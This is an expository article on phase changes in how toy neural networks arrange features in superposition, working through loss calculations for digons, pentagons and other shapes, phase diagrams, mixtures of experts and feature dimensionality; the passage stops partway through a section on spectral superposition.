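# Phase changes in feature geometry in toy models of superposition

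## The toy model and what a phase change means in it

A neural network turns each input into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes that vector from layer to layer. Much research on how networks work internally starts from the idea that properties of the input, such as "written in French" or "mentions a dog", correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. A space of m dimensions can contain at most m directions at right angles to one another, but a network may be able to use far more properties than that. Superposition is when a network represents more properties than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap.

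Superposition is hard to study in large networks because nobody has a list of the properties they represent. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 study from the AI company Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained very small networks on synthetic data, so that they knew every property in advance and could read its direction from the weights. The directions formed definite shapes, including opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons, and a small change in the data could replace one shape with another. Elhage and colleagues called these replacements phase changes, by analogy with ice, water and steam. The replacements bear on whether a network can change how it encodes a concept while still representing that concept.

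### Data, network and loss

In the toy model, each of the n features is one coordinate of the input x and stands for a property that a larger network might represent. On each training example, feature i is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Its density, p = 1 − S, is the probability that it is active (nonzero). Elhage and colleagues made the data sparse because most real properties are absent most of the time. For example, few patches of an image contain a dog's head. With five independent features at S = 0.9, about 59 per cent of inputs are entirely zero, 33 per cent have exactly one active feature and 8 per cent have two or more.

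The network squeezes x into a hidden vector h with m coordinates, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild x from it:

h = Wx

y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here W is a matrix with m rows and n columns, Wᵀ is the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged, and b is a list of n adjustable constants, the biases. The ReLU replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others alone. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the average of

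L = Σ I_i (x_i − y_i)²

over inputs, where the sum runs over the features and the importance I_i sets how heavily an error on feature i counts.

If only feature i is active, the hidden vector is x_i times the feature vector W_i, the i-th column of W. The length of W_i shows whether the network represents the feature. In trained networks, this length is near 1 for represented features and near 0 for dropped ones. The bias can still supply a dropped feature's average value as a constant guess.

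One example has five features of unequal importance and two hidden dimensions. When trained on dense data, the network represents the two most important features in separate dimensions and drops the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity, it represents four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon.

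### Interference and the digon

Written out for a single feature, the output is

y_i = ReLU( ‖W_i‖² x_i + Σ (W_i · W_j) x_j + b_i )

with the sum taken over all the other features j. The first term is the signal. The sum is interference, the false signal that other active features produce in the readout of feature i. Its size depends on the inner products W_i · W_j, which are zero for vectors at right angles, positive for vectors that point in similar directions and negative for vectors that point apart.

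The simplest arrangement with interference is the digon, or antipodal pair, in which two features lie on one line and point in opposite directions. If W = [1, −1], then h = x_1 − x_2. When feature 1 is 0.7 and feature 2 is off, h = 0.7 and the outputs are ReLU(0.7) = 0.7 and ReLU(−0.7) = 0, which match the inputs. When both features are 0.7, they cancel, so h = 0 and the network gives the same output as when both features are off.

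So the digon fails only when both features are active. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate the resulting error for a simplified case in which an active feature always has the value 1. Both features are active with probability p², and both are then lost, so the expected squared error is 2p². Giving one feature the whole dimension and always outputting zero for the other has an expected error of p, so the digon is better whenever p is below 1/2. Shi and colleagues note that a decoder does better if it outputs the dropped feature's average instead of zero, and compared with that decoder, the digon has lower error only when p is below 1/3. Whichever of these decoders is used, the digon is always better when the data is sparse enough, because its error falls as p² while the error from dropping a feature falls as p.

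### Why a linear network gains nothing from overlap

All this depends on the ReLU. Without it, the digon's response to feature 1 at 0.7 would be 0.7 and −0.7, a false reading as large as the true one. Elhage and colleagues adapt an older analysis of linear networks to show what follows. For a network with no ReLU the loss behaves like

Σ I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ I_j (W_j · W_i)²

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. They call the first part feature benefit, since it shrinks as the network represents more features, and the second part interference. With two equally important features in one dimension, W = [1, 0] costs 1, for the dropped feature. The digon W = [1, −1] costs 2. Shortening both of its vectors to a length of 0.71 brings the cost back down to 1, so sharing the dimension can at best break even.

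A linear network would do no better with a separate matrix for decoding. Shi and colleagues show that when features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, no pair of linear maps through m dimensions can reduce the error below n − m times the variance of one feature. Keeping m features and dropping the rest gives exactly this error. When importances differ, the linear network keeps the m most important features. Making all the features equally sparser doesn't change this, because a linear readout picks up false signal from every active neighbour, whether or not its own feature is active.

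Linear networks don't benefit from overlap when features are uncorrelated, as in the basic toy model, but they can when features are correlated. The best linear network of this kind projects the data onto its top m principal components, the directions along which the data vary most. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that these directions mix features that tend to occur together, and the signal that leaks from one feature into another then helps to reconstruct the second.

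### What the ReLU changes

To see where the ReLU intervenes, Elhage and colleagues split the loss according to how many features are active. On very sparse data, inputs with no active feature or just one make up nearly everything. For inputs with one active feature, at value 1, the loss is

Σ I_i (1 − ReLU(‖W_i‖² + b_i))² + Σ I_j ReLU(W_j · W_i + b_j)²

The toy model adds a ReLU and a bias to the linear formula, which changes how overlap between features affects error. When only feature i is active, the ReLU outputs zero for feature j if W_j · W_i is negative and the bias is not positive. Zero is the correct output for an inactive feature, so the negative interference causes no error.

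Positive interference still causes error, but a negative bias can reduce it. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) calculated the pentagon's exact dimensions for data in which one feature is active at a time. Its vectors have length 1.17 and its biases are −0.28. Neighbouring vectors have a dot product of 0.42, so a feature active at value 1 produces a false reading of 0.14 in each neighbour, and a feature active below about 0.67 produces none. The bias also reduces each feature's own signal, which is why the vectors are longer than 1.

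Negative interference causes errors when several features are active at once. Three feature vectors spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane all overlap negatively, so the ReLU recovers any one feature exactly when it alone is active. But if all three features are equally active, their vectors sum to zero. This gives the same hidden state as an empty input, so no decoder could tell the two inputs apart.

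Representing another feature removes the error of ignoring it but adds interference with the features already represented, so training has to balance the two. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) treats this as dividing a fixed number of dimensions among the features. At the optimum, a small increase in allocation would reduce the loss equally for every feature that shares dimensions. A feature gets nothing if even its first small allocation would reduce the loss by less than this, and it gets a dimension to itself if the benefit of a further increase is still greater than this when it has a full dimension. The paper's network uses squares instead of the ReLU and performs a different task, so the boundaries between these outcomes fall elsewhere, but its features are also either ignored, given shared dimensions or given their own.

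### Rotations and the Gram matrix

Comparing the arrangements in two networks takes some care, because the hidden space has no preferred axes. Let O be any rotation or reflection of that space and replace W with OW. Since OᵀO is the identity matrix,

(OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀOᵀOW = WᵀW

and the output ReLU(WᵀWx + b) is the same for every input. Every feature vector has moved and the network's behaviour has not changed at all.

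Suppose two networks each represent four features as two digons at right angles. In one network the digons lie along the coordinate axes, and in the other they lie at 45 degrees to the axes. Feature 1 has the vector (1, 0) in the first network and (0.71, 0.71) in the second. This difference comes only from the random starting weights, but someone comparing the columns of W would conclude that the feature had been re-encoded.

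The Gram matrix, WᵀW, does not have this ambiguity. Its diagonal holds the squared lengths of the feature vectors, and its other entries hold their overlaps. Two weight matrices of the same size have the same Gram matrix exactly when one is a rotation or reflection of the other, and the Gram matrix and the biases together determine the output. It is therefore the only part of W that can be meaningfully compared across separately trained networks. (Elhage and colleagues remove the ambiguity from their pictures by first rotating the solutions into alignment.) W can be rotated without changing the output because the hidden layer is linear, whereas a ReLU applied to the hidden vector would make the output depend on the choice of axes.

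A second symmetry applies when all features have the same sparsity and importance. Swapping features then leaves the loss unchanged, as Chen and colleagues note, but unlike the first symmetry, it can change the Gram matrix. For example, feature 1 may sit opposite feature 2 in one network and opposite feature 3 in another. The shape and the loss are the same in both networks, but feature 1 gets its interference from a different feature in each, so the encodings differ.

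### Three kinds of phase change

Elhage and colleagues use "phase change" to mean any "discontinuous change" and say they do not intend the stricter meaning from physics. Researchers have since applied the term to three different events in the same toy model.

A static phase change is an abrupt change in the best arrangement as a researcher varies a setting such as sparsity or importance. A phase diagram maps the best arrangement against such settings. For the smallest diagram, with two features in one dimension, Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at every combination of settings. Each point therefore represents separate networks trained from scratch on their own data, so the diagram doesn't show whether a network trained on one side of a boundary would switch if its data later changed. Training can also get stuck. Shi and colleagues stress that the measured diagrams show the solutions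 that training reached, which may not be the best available.

A dynamical transition happens within a single network during training. Chen and colleagues define it using critical points, which are arrangements of the weights where the slope of the loss is zero and training becomes very slow. The weights stay near one critical point for a while, then move close to another without passing near a third. The loss curve shows a plateau, a sudden drop and often another plateau.

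A Bayesian transition occurs as the number of samples grows, rather than during a training run. Bayesian statistics assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights, given the samples seen so far. Most of this probability may be near one arrangement when there are few samples and near another when there are more. The transition occurs at the sample size where the second arrangement becomes more probable than the first. Chen and colleagues found such a transition from pentagon to hexagon in a network with six features and two hidden dimensions, but never saw a training run make the same change. They conclude that either kind of transition can occur without the other, since probability can shift between two arrangements even when they are far apart in the space of weights or separated by a high loss barrier.

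### First-order and continuous changes

Transitions also differ in whether the optimal weights jump or change continuously. In a first-order change, two separate solutions coexist and their losses cross. Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025), in *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, describe such a crossing as the penalty on large weights increases. At a critical penalty strength, two distinct minima have equal loss, and beyond it the minimum that had been higher becomes the lowest. The optimal weights jump at that point, but the lowest achievable loss has only a kink. Ziyin and Ueda (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, call a transition first-order if the slope of the lowest loss jumps, and second-order if the slope is continuous but its rate of change jumps. They also prove that the lowest loss itself can never jump in a network of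 finite depth. In a continuous change, the optimum moves gradually from one arrangement to the other, as when a feature vector grows from zero length.

Two features in one dimension are enough to produce both smooth and abrupt changes in the best solution. Tom McGrath, a researcher at DeepMind, solved this case exactly, without biases, in a comment published alongside the paper by Elhage and colleagues. In one range of settings, the best weights change smoothly with sparsity. In another, the best solution appears to jump from the digon to an arrangement in which both feature vectors point the same way.

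A network with two weights can have a sharp transition because the optimum of a loss is an exact minimum, which Ziyin and Ueda treat as a system at zero temperature. Physical systems need a practically infinite number of particles to have a sharp transition, because thermal motion blurs the transitions of smaller systems. Bayesian transitions also blur, because probability shifts from one arrangement to the other over a range of sample sizes. Size matters for sharpness in toy models too when the quantity being measured is a proportion of many features. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) track the fraction of features that a network represents as its hidden layer widens. The fraction climbs to 1 without a jump, so they class the transition as continuous. They add that it is strictly sharp only in the limit where the width and the numbers of total and active features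 all become very large.

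## Why a small change in sparsity or importance can flip the best arrangement

The best arrangement is the one with the lowest loss, so it changes wherever the losses of two arrangements cross. With two features and one hidden dimension, a few lines of algebra give the crossings.

### Two features in one dimension

Let feature 1 have importance 1 and feature 2 importance I, let both have density p, and leave out the biases. An active feature is uniform between 0 and 1, so its mean square is 1/3, and over all inputs the mean square is p/3. There are three simple ways to use the single dimension:

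- W = [1, 0] reproduces feature 1 exactly and outputs zero for feature 2. Its loss is I p/3.
- W = [0, 1] does the reverse. Its loss is p/3.
- The digon W = [1, −1] is exact unless both features are active. When they are, the output for the larger feature is too small by the value of the smaller one, and the output for the smaller one is zero. Both errors therefore equal the smaller of the two values, which has a mean square of 1/6. Both features are active with probability p², so the loss is (1 + I)p²/6.

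The digon's loss equals that of the better single-feature solution at

p = 2I/(1 + I) for I up to 1

p = 2/(1 + I) for I above 1

and the digon is better at any lower density. If feature 2 has a tenth of the importance of feature 1, the boundary is at p = 0.18, so the digon wins only when each feature is absent from more than 82 per cent of inputs. If the two are equally important, the boundary is at p = 1 and the digon beats dropping a feature at every density below that. At I = 10 the boundary is back at 0.18, but now feature 1 is the one to drop on denser data.

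Unequal importance makes the digon less favorable because both features have the same error when they are active together. Adding an unimportant feature with importance I reduces the loss by at most I p/3, but it adds p²/6 to the important feature's loss however small I is.

The boundary also depends on the feature values. In the case Shi and colleagues calculate, every active feature has the value 1 and the boundary is p = 1/2. When values are spread between 0 and 1, the model still recovers part of the larger feature when two collide, and the boundary for equal features moves up to 1.

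These hand-calculated formulas assume that every feature vector has a length of exactly 0 or 1 and that there is no bias. Adding a bias that supplies the dropped feature's average, p/2, lowers the loss of W = [1, 0] from I p/3 to I(p/3 − p²/4). If the digon still has no bias, the boundary for I up to 1 moves to p = 4I/(2 + 5I), which is 0.16 at I = 0.1 and 0.57 at I = 1. The bias therefore moves the boundary only a little when feature 2 is unimportant, but a lot when the features matter equally. A small positive bias also helps the digon, whose outputs are too low whenever both features are active. It makes up part of that shortfall and moves the boundary part of the way back.

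### The measured diagram

Elhage and colleagues drew the same diagram by training networks. They fixed feature 1's importance at 1, varied feature 2's from 0.1 to 10, and varied the density of both features from 1 down to 0.01. They trained ten networks at each point, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They coloured each point according to whether feature 2 was not represented, shared the dimension with feature 1, or was the only feature represented in it.

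The diagram of trained networks had the same three regions as the theoretical diagram, which compared the losses of the weights [1, 0], [0, 1] and [1, −1]. In both diagrams, the length of feature 2's vector and its overlap with feature 1 changed abruptly at the boundaries. McGrath, and separately Kshitij Sachan of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reproduced the experiment with their own code.

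Measured diagrams can still mislead at high sparsity, because rare features take longer to learn. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a sweep that included networks with 20 features and 20 hidden dimensions, so every feature can have its own dimension and none should share one. After 1,500 training steps, about 8 per cent of features appeared to share a dimension at S = 0.95, and 82 per cent at S = 0.99. After 8,000 steps, none did. At S = 0.99 a feature is active on one input in a hundred, so its weights receive few useful updates. Training more networks at each point doesn't fix this, because they all still stop training too early.

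### Letting the weights vary

Another limitation of comparing fixed shapes is that the result can only change in jumps, because it has to be one of the listed solutions. Even if the true optimum changed gradually from one shape to another, the comparison would show a sharp boundary between them.

McGrath avoids this by calculating the expected loss exactly for every pair of weights, again without biases. The calculation treats inputs with zero, one and two active features separately. In each case, it integrates only over the values that make the ReLU's argument positive, where the ReLU has no effect and the integrand is a polynomial. McGrath could then plot the whole loss surface and find its lowest points.

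Many of the minima resembled one of the three fixed shapes, though often with different lengths. Between two of McGrath's example settings, the minimum moved smoothly through the space of weights as sparsity changed. McGrath uses this to explain why the measured diagram is blurred around the point where its three regions meet. Near that point, at least, the boundary in the fixed-shape diagram represents a gradual change.

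The analysis also revealed a solution that Elhage and colleagues had not considered. When sparsity is low and both features are important, W₁ and W₂ can both be close to 1/√2, or about 0.71. McGrath calls this the "confused feature" regime. The hidden value is (x₁ + x₂)/√2, and both outputs equal the average of the two features. The network therefore outputs 0.4 for each feature whether feature 1 is at 0.8 and feature 2 is off, or the reverse. The transition between the digon and this solution appears to be a jump.

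At equal importance, comparing fixed shapes is enough to show what kind of jump occurs. The confused solution's error on each feature is half the difference between x₁ and x₂, so its total loss is p/3 − p²/4. The digon's loss is p²/3. The two losses are equal at p = 4/7 (about 0.571). At p = 0.55 the digon has the lower loss, 0.101 against 0.108, and at p = 0.60 the confused solution does, 0.110 against 0.120.

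This is a first-order change because the slope of the lowest achievable loss changes abruptly where the two loss curves cross. At the crossing, p = 4/7, both solutions have a loss of 0.109, so the lowest loss itself has no gap. As density increases past this point, its slope drops from 2p/3 = 0.38 per unit of density for the digon to 1/3 − p/2 = 0.05 for the confused solution, and the best weights jump from (1, −1) to (0.71, 0.71). A small change in density can reverse the ranking because the two losses are nearly equal near the crossing, even though the weights are far apart. For the same reason, a network left with the wrong solution close to the boundary has only slightly higher loss than the best one.

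*Exact Phase Transitions in TMS* (Gerraty, 2023, conference slides) gives the solution for the equal-importance case with the weights free to vary. The confused solution keeps its weights of 0.71 at every density. The digon's vectors have length 1 on very sparse data and lengthen to 1.06 at the crossing as the data become denser. This lowers the digon's loss a little, so the crossing moves from p = 0.571 to p = 0.582. The fixed-shape calculation is therefore close, and the change is still first-order.

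Gerraty also found that both solutions are local minima at every sparsity. Suppose a trained network has settled into the digon at p = 0.5, and the density of its data then rises to 0.65. The confused solution now has the lower loss, but gradient descent from points near the digon still leads back to the digon. Any path between the two solutions passes through a point where one weight is zero, and the loss there is at least p/3. At the density where the two solutions have equal loss, this bound is 0.19, compared with a loss of 0.11 at either minimum. Small training steps would therefore leave the network in the digon indefinitely.

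Networks trained from scratch can miss the best solution too. McGrath notes that near a transition, the global minimum can have a much smaller basin of attraction than the local minima. (A basin of attraction is the set of starting weights from which training leads to a given minimum.)

In the confused solution, the two feature vectors are identical, so no readout can recover which feature produced a given hidden value. If a network moved from the digon to this solution, the change in encoding would erase the distinction between the features, and they would not survive as separate concepts.

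The advantage of averaging the features over dropping one also comes partly from leaving out the bias. With a bias, W = [1, 0] can drop one feature and guess its mean, which gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4 at equal importance, the same as the confused solution. Shi and colleagues similarly conclude from McGrath's result that the boundaries hold for a particular distribution of features, activation function and objective.

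### Three features in two dimensions

With a second hidden dimension there is room for changes that keep every feature. Elhage and colleagues gave two features an importance of 1, varied the importance I of a third, "extra" feature, and compared four solutions. They describe each by the input direction that W ignores, meaning the combination of features that W maps to zero. With unit vectors and no bias, the losses follow directly from the two-feature case:

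| Direction that W ignores | Arrangement | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | Features 1 and 2 have a dimension each; the extra feature is missing | I p/3 |
| (1, 0, 0) | Feature 2 and the extra feature have a dimension each; feature 1 is missing | p/3 |
| (0, 1, 1) | Feature 2 and the extra feature form a digon; feature 1 has its own dimension | (1 + I)p²/6 |
| (1, 1, 0) | Features 1 and 2 form a digon; the extra feature has its own dimension | p²/3 |

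When the extra feature is less important than the others, it is either missing or part of a digon, and the boundary between the two cases is p = 2I/(1 + I), as before. When it is more important, it has its own dimension and the other two features share one, at any density below 1. Adding a bias changes the best arrangement on dense data, where it becomes better to drop feature 1 or 2 and output its average. For I > 1, this happens at densities above 4/7.

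The line at I = 1 separates two arrangements that both represent all three features. As I rises past 1, feature 2 stops sharing a dimension with the extra feature and shares one with feature 1 instead. In the Gram matrix, the overlap between feature 2 and the extra feature goes from −1 to 0, and the overlap between features 1 and 2 goes from 0 to −1. Feature 1, which had a dimension to itself, now gets interference from feature 2. Yet the output for each feature is still exact unless the feature sharing its dimension is also active, which is rare on sparse data.

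Here the best encoding changes abruptly while every concept in it remains available. A small difference in loss drives the change. At p = 0.1 and I = 0.9, the better arrangement has a loss of 0.0032 and the other has a loss of 0.0033.

"Toy Models of Superposition" leaves out a fifth candidate, the triangle, in which all three features overlap and W maps (1, 1, 1) to zero. With feature vectors fixed at unit length and no bias, including it would not change which arrangement is best. The regular triangle's loss is (2 + I)(p²/8 + p³/24), which is higher than that of the better digon arrangement at every importance and density. With three equal features at p = 0.1, for example, the triangle's loss is 0.0039 and the digon arrangement's is 0.0033. The triangle's overlaps are weaker, but three pairs of features can interfere instead of one.

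### When capacity jumps and when it moves smoothly

The sharpness of these boundaries also depends on what the network has to compute. Scherlis and colleagues analyzed this dependence in 2022 for a quadratic network, which has to output a weighted sum of the squares of its inputs. They measure a feature's share of the hidden space by its capacity, which is the same as feature dimensionality. Capacity is 0 for a missing feature, 1 for a feature with its own dimension, and 1/2 for each member of a digon.

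In their network, the outcome depends on the kurtosis of the features. For a feature with a mean of zero, kurtosis is the average fourth power of its value divided by the square of its average square. It is high when the feature is usually zero and occasionally large. If a feature is nonzero with probability p, and its nonzero values are spread evenly over a range centered on zero, the kurtosis is 1.8/p. It therefore rises as the data become sparser, and equals 3 at p = 0.6.

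At a kurtosis of 3 or below, each increase in a feature's capacity is worth at least as much as the previous one, so the best arrangement gives the most important features a full dimension each and the others none. When a feature's importance rises above that of the features it competes with, its capacity jumps from 0 to 1. Above a kurtosis of 3, extra capacity has diminishing returns, so dividing dimensions among features is better, and capacity changes smoothly with importance.

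The formulas that Scherlis and colleagues derive show how wide the smooth region can be. With six features in three dimensions, five of them with importance 1, and a density of 0.1, the sixth feature gets no capacity until its importance reaches 0.18. Its share then climbs continuously, passing 1/2 at an importance of 1 and reaching a full dimension at 2.1. At a density of 0.6 or more, a single jump at an importance of 1 replaces this climb. The diagram therefore has a line of first-order changes that ends at a critical point. At higher sparsity the change is continuous, but the capacity curve has kinks where sharing starts and stops.

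For comparison, Scherlis and colleagues also trained the network of Elhage and colleagues with six features, in three and in five dimensions. It had a large region in which the capacity of the varied feature stayed close to 1/2. They attribute this plateau to digons, in which two features share one dimension. The two features' capacities add up to 1 and are proportional to the squares of their vectors' lengths, so giving one feature a larger share means making its vector longer or its partner's shorter. Their account suggests that the plateau is so flat because this network has to return each feature at its original size, which holds both lengths near 1 and both shares near 1/2. The quadratic network tends to put all its shared features in one large group, where it can adjust their shares freely. Sparse data therefore produced plateaus and steps in the network of Elhage and colleagues and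 a gradual slope in the quadratic network.

How much the activation function matters depends on the model. When Scherlis and colleagues replaced the squares in the quadratic network with ReLU or GeLU, a smoothed version of ReLU, the diagram kept its general shape, with a sharp jump at mild sparsity and a smoother transition at high sparsity. In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Sachan reported that the diagrams for their network look "quite different depending on the activation function", with some functions producing more sharing than others.

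### Mixtures of experts

Changing the architecture can blur the boundaries further. In a mixture of experts, a design common in large language models, a router sends each input to one or a few of several smaller networks, called experts. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) built toy versions in which each expert was the usual toy model with its own weights, and the router chose one expert per input. They tested two features with one dimension per expert, three features with one dimension, and three features with two dimensions. For each combination of sparsity and importance, they trained ten models and kept the one with the lowest loss.

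Chaudhari and colleagues found clear boundaries in all three cases with a single expert, which is the ordinary toy model. With two or three experts, the sharp boundaries largely disappeared. One expert usually specialised in the most important feature, and features shared dimensions less. At sparsities from roughly 0.48 to 0.7, neighbouring points in some diagrams switched irregularly between dropping the last feature, sharing its dimension and giving it a dimension of its own. They suggest that these solutions have similar losses in this range. They also found that losses varied more from point to point as they added experts, and they attribute this to less stable training, which could produce the same irregular pattern.

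Routing plausibly explains the change. In the ordinary toy model, the data determine how often two features are active together. In a mixture of experts, the router affects which inputs each expert receives. Chaudhari and colleagues compared three trained models, each with two features and three one-dimensional experts. The best model sent inputs with only feature 1 to one expert, inputs with only feature 2 to another, and inputs with both to the third. Two of the experts therefore never received both features at once, so the overall density of the data no longer determined the best arrangement inside each expert.

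Part of the effect may come from added dimensions, because the comparison kept the size of each expert fixed as the number of experts grew. Two one-dimensional experts can give two features a dimension each, which removes the shortage that caused the original boundary. With three features, they have too few dimensions, and in that case Chaudhari and colleagues still saw a mostly discrete boundary in one expert, at sparsities between 0.5 and 0.7.

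## Equal features and the shapes they form

A researcher can list the possible arrangements of two or three features and compare their losses, but hundreds of features have too many arrangements to list. Elhage and colleagues instead trained networks and measured the arrangements that formed. Each network had 400 features and 30 hidden dimensions. All the features in a network had the same importance and sparsity, and the level of sparsity varied across networks. Because no feature had an advantage over any other, any pattern had to come from the loss or from training.

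### Dimensions per feature

The simplest measurement is a count of the features that a network represents. The squared Frobenius norm of W, written ‖W‖²_F, is the sum of the squares of all its entries, which is also the sum of the squared lengths of the feature vectors. A represented feature adds about 1 to it and a dropped feature about 0. Dividing the number of hidden dimensions by this count gives the dimensions per feature:

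D* = m / ‖W‖²_F

A network that represents 30 features in 30 dimensions has D* = 1, and one that represents 60 has D* = 1/2.

Sparser data let a network represent more features, so D* falls as sparsity rises. Elhage and colleagues found that it plateaus at 1 and again at 1/2, where it stays over a wide range of sparsities. They inspected the weights at the second plateau and found the features in digons. The exact size of the network made little difference. The total number of features did not matter as long as it was much larger than m, and doubling m doubled the number of features represented.

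Geometry helps explain why the plateau at 1/2 is so wide. In m dimensions, at most 2m vectors can all be at least 90° apart, and digons reach this limit. A network with more than two features per dimension must therefore have some positive interference, which causes errors even when only one feature is active.

### A feature's share of a dimension

D* is an average, so it can hide differences between features. To measure each feature separately, Elhage and colleagues defined feature dimensionality:

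D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

Here Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including feature i. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents feature i, and the denominator measures how much all the features together lie along its direction.

For shapes made of unit vectors, the calculation is short:

- In a digon, each feature has an overlap of 1 with itself and −1 with its partner, so D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.
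- In a triangle, the overlap with each of the other two features is −1/2, so D = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.
- In a pentagon, the overlap is 0.309 with the two nearest features and −0.809 with the two furthest. The squares of these four overlaps add up to 1.5, so D = 1/2.5 = 2/5.

Lengthening all the vectors in a shape equally leaves D unchanged, so the pentagon's longer vectors do not affect its value.

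When Elhage and colleagues plotted D_i for every feature in every network, the points clustered at a few fractions:

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | D for each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Digon | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |
| Not represented | – | – | 0 |

A square antiprism is a cube with its top face twisted by 45 degrees. The list has no cluster at 1, although D* has a plateau there. On fully dense data, representing individual features is no better than representing mixtures of them, so the network picks 30 arbitrary directions in input space. The features' squared lengths still add up to about 30, which gives D* = 1, but this total is spread over 400 features, so D_i averages only 0.075.

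Between the plateaus, D* changes because the mix of shapes changes. Suppose 20 of the 30 dimensions hold digons and the other 10 hold pentagons. The network then represents 40 + 25 = 65 features. D* is about 0.46, but the 40 features in digons each have a dimensionality of 1/2 and the 25 in pentagons each have 2/5. Elhage and colleagues compare superposition, which includes several distinct arrangements of features, to ice, which has several crystal structures. A feature's dimensionality can also jump from one level to another during training.

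A rough calculation shows why the mix of shapes depends on sparsity. On very sparse data, leaving out a feature adds about p/3 to the loss, so the shapes can be compared by how much loss they remove per hidden dimension. A dimension that holds one feature removes 0.33p. Tetrahedra remove 0.44p, triangles 0.50p and digons 0.67p, because they fit more features into each dimension and make no error when a single feature is active. Pentagons fit 2.5 features into each dimension. With the lengths and biases that Chen and colleagues calculated, positive interference and the negative bias add about 0.016p of loss per feature, but the pentagon still removes about 0.79p per dimension.

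Denser data favour digons over pentagons, because features are active together more often. Above p = 4/7, as in the two-feature case, a dimension is better used for a single feature. With unit vectors and no bias for represented features, triangles are never the best choice, because digons remove more loss than triangles at densities below 0.74 and dedicated dimensions remove more than triangles above 0.49. The triangles in trained networks may depend on adjusted lengths and biases, or training may have settled on a slightly worse arrangement.

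### Spreading points on a sphere

Several of these shapes are also solutions to the Thomson problem, which *A Novel Symmetric Four Dimensional Polytope Found Using Optimization Strategies* describes as finding the lowest-energy positions for N equal charges on the surface of a sphere. The charges repel one another, so they spread out. Four charges form a tetrahedron and six form an octahedron.

Elhage and colleagues derive the connection from the loss on inputs with one active feature. Suppose all features are equally important, represented features have length 1, dropped features have length 0, and the biases are zero. The part of the loss that measures how well the network reproduces the active feature is then constant. For an active feature with value 1, only the interference remains:

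Σ ReLU(W_i · W_j)²

where the sum runs over all pairs of different features. Each represented feature is a point on a sphere, and the loss rises when two points are close together. Minimizing it therefore means spreading the points out, as in the Thomson problem, though with a different formula for the energy.

The formula helps explain why eight features form an antiprism. In a cube, each corner has three neighbours with an overlap of 1/3, so the squares of its positive overlaps add up to 0.33. Twisting the top face by 45 degrees reduces this sum to 0.26. The cube isn't a minimum of the Thomson problem either.

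Electric charges repel at any distance, but feature vectors stop repelling once they are 90 degrees apart, so many arrangements tie. For example, three features in two dimensions have zero interference both as a triangle and as a digon with the third feature at right angles to it. Inputs with two active features break the tie. Elhage and colleagues suggest that an equilateral triangle is the best strategy for three equal features, but the earlier comparison, which used unit vectors and no bias, favoured the digon arrangement.

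Digons, triangles and tetrahedra are regular simplices, which have one more point than dimensions and equal distances between all points. A simplex loses exactly one direction of the input, (1, 1, …, 1), in which all its features are equally active. Elhage and colleagues call this "minimal possible superposition", since on sparse data the features are rarely all active together.

### Small shapes at right angles

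Elhage and colleagues found shapes that fit in one, two or three dimensions, although the Thomson problem in 30 dimensions could have solutions that involve all 30 at once. They explain this with tegum products, which combine two shapes by placing them in subspaces at right angles to each other, with a common centre.

Some solutions of the ordinary Thomson problem have this structure. *Polyhedra in physics, chemistry and geometry* (Atiyah and Sutcliffe, 2003) gives the solution for seven charges as a pentagonal bipyramid, which has a pentagon around the equator and a digon through the poles. If seven features shared three dimensions equally, each would have D = 3/7. In the tegum product, the five features in the pentagon have 2/5 each and the two in the digon have 1/2 each, and these also add up to three dimensions. Elhage and colleagues observed points at 2/5 and 1/2, and none of their clusters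 is at 3/7. Five features in three dimensions similarly split into a triangle and a digon, with levels of 2/3 and 1/2 instead of a common 3/5. An octahedron is also a tegum product, made of three digons at right angles.

Features in different factors of a tegum product are orthogonal, so they do not interfere with each other. In a network that represents 65 features, a feature in a pentagon gets interference only from the other four in its pentagon. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this is why the networks tend to form small shapes, since interference from many features at once could greatly increase the loss.

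Elhage and colleagues suggest that solutions in many dimensions may often be products of solutions in one, two and three dimensions, but they do not rule out shapes that need more than three. *Generalized Thomson problem in arbitrary dimensions and non-euclidean geometries* (2013) reports that the lowest-energy arrangements in four dimensions include the pentatope, the simplex with five points. Features in a pentatope would have D = 4/5, a level that Elhage and colleagues do not list.

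### Why a full hidden space gives simple fractions

The D_i of all the features sum to at most m. Elhage and colleagues noticed that the total was close to m when the features were packed efficiently. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) starts from this observation and shows what it implies about the shapes.

Ivanov and colleagues trained networks with 1,024 equal features at 32 hidden widths, from 16 to 512, and 50 sparsities, from 0 to 0.99. They ran each combination twice, for a total of 3,200 networks. In all of them, the total dimensionality of the features was approximately equal to the hidden width, m. They call this saturation, because the features use up the whole hidden space.

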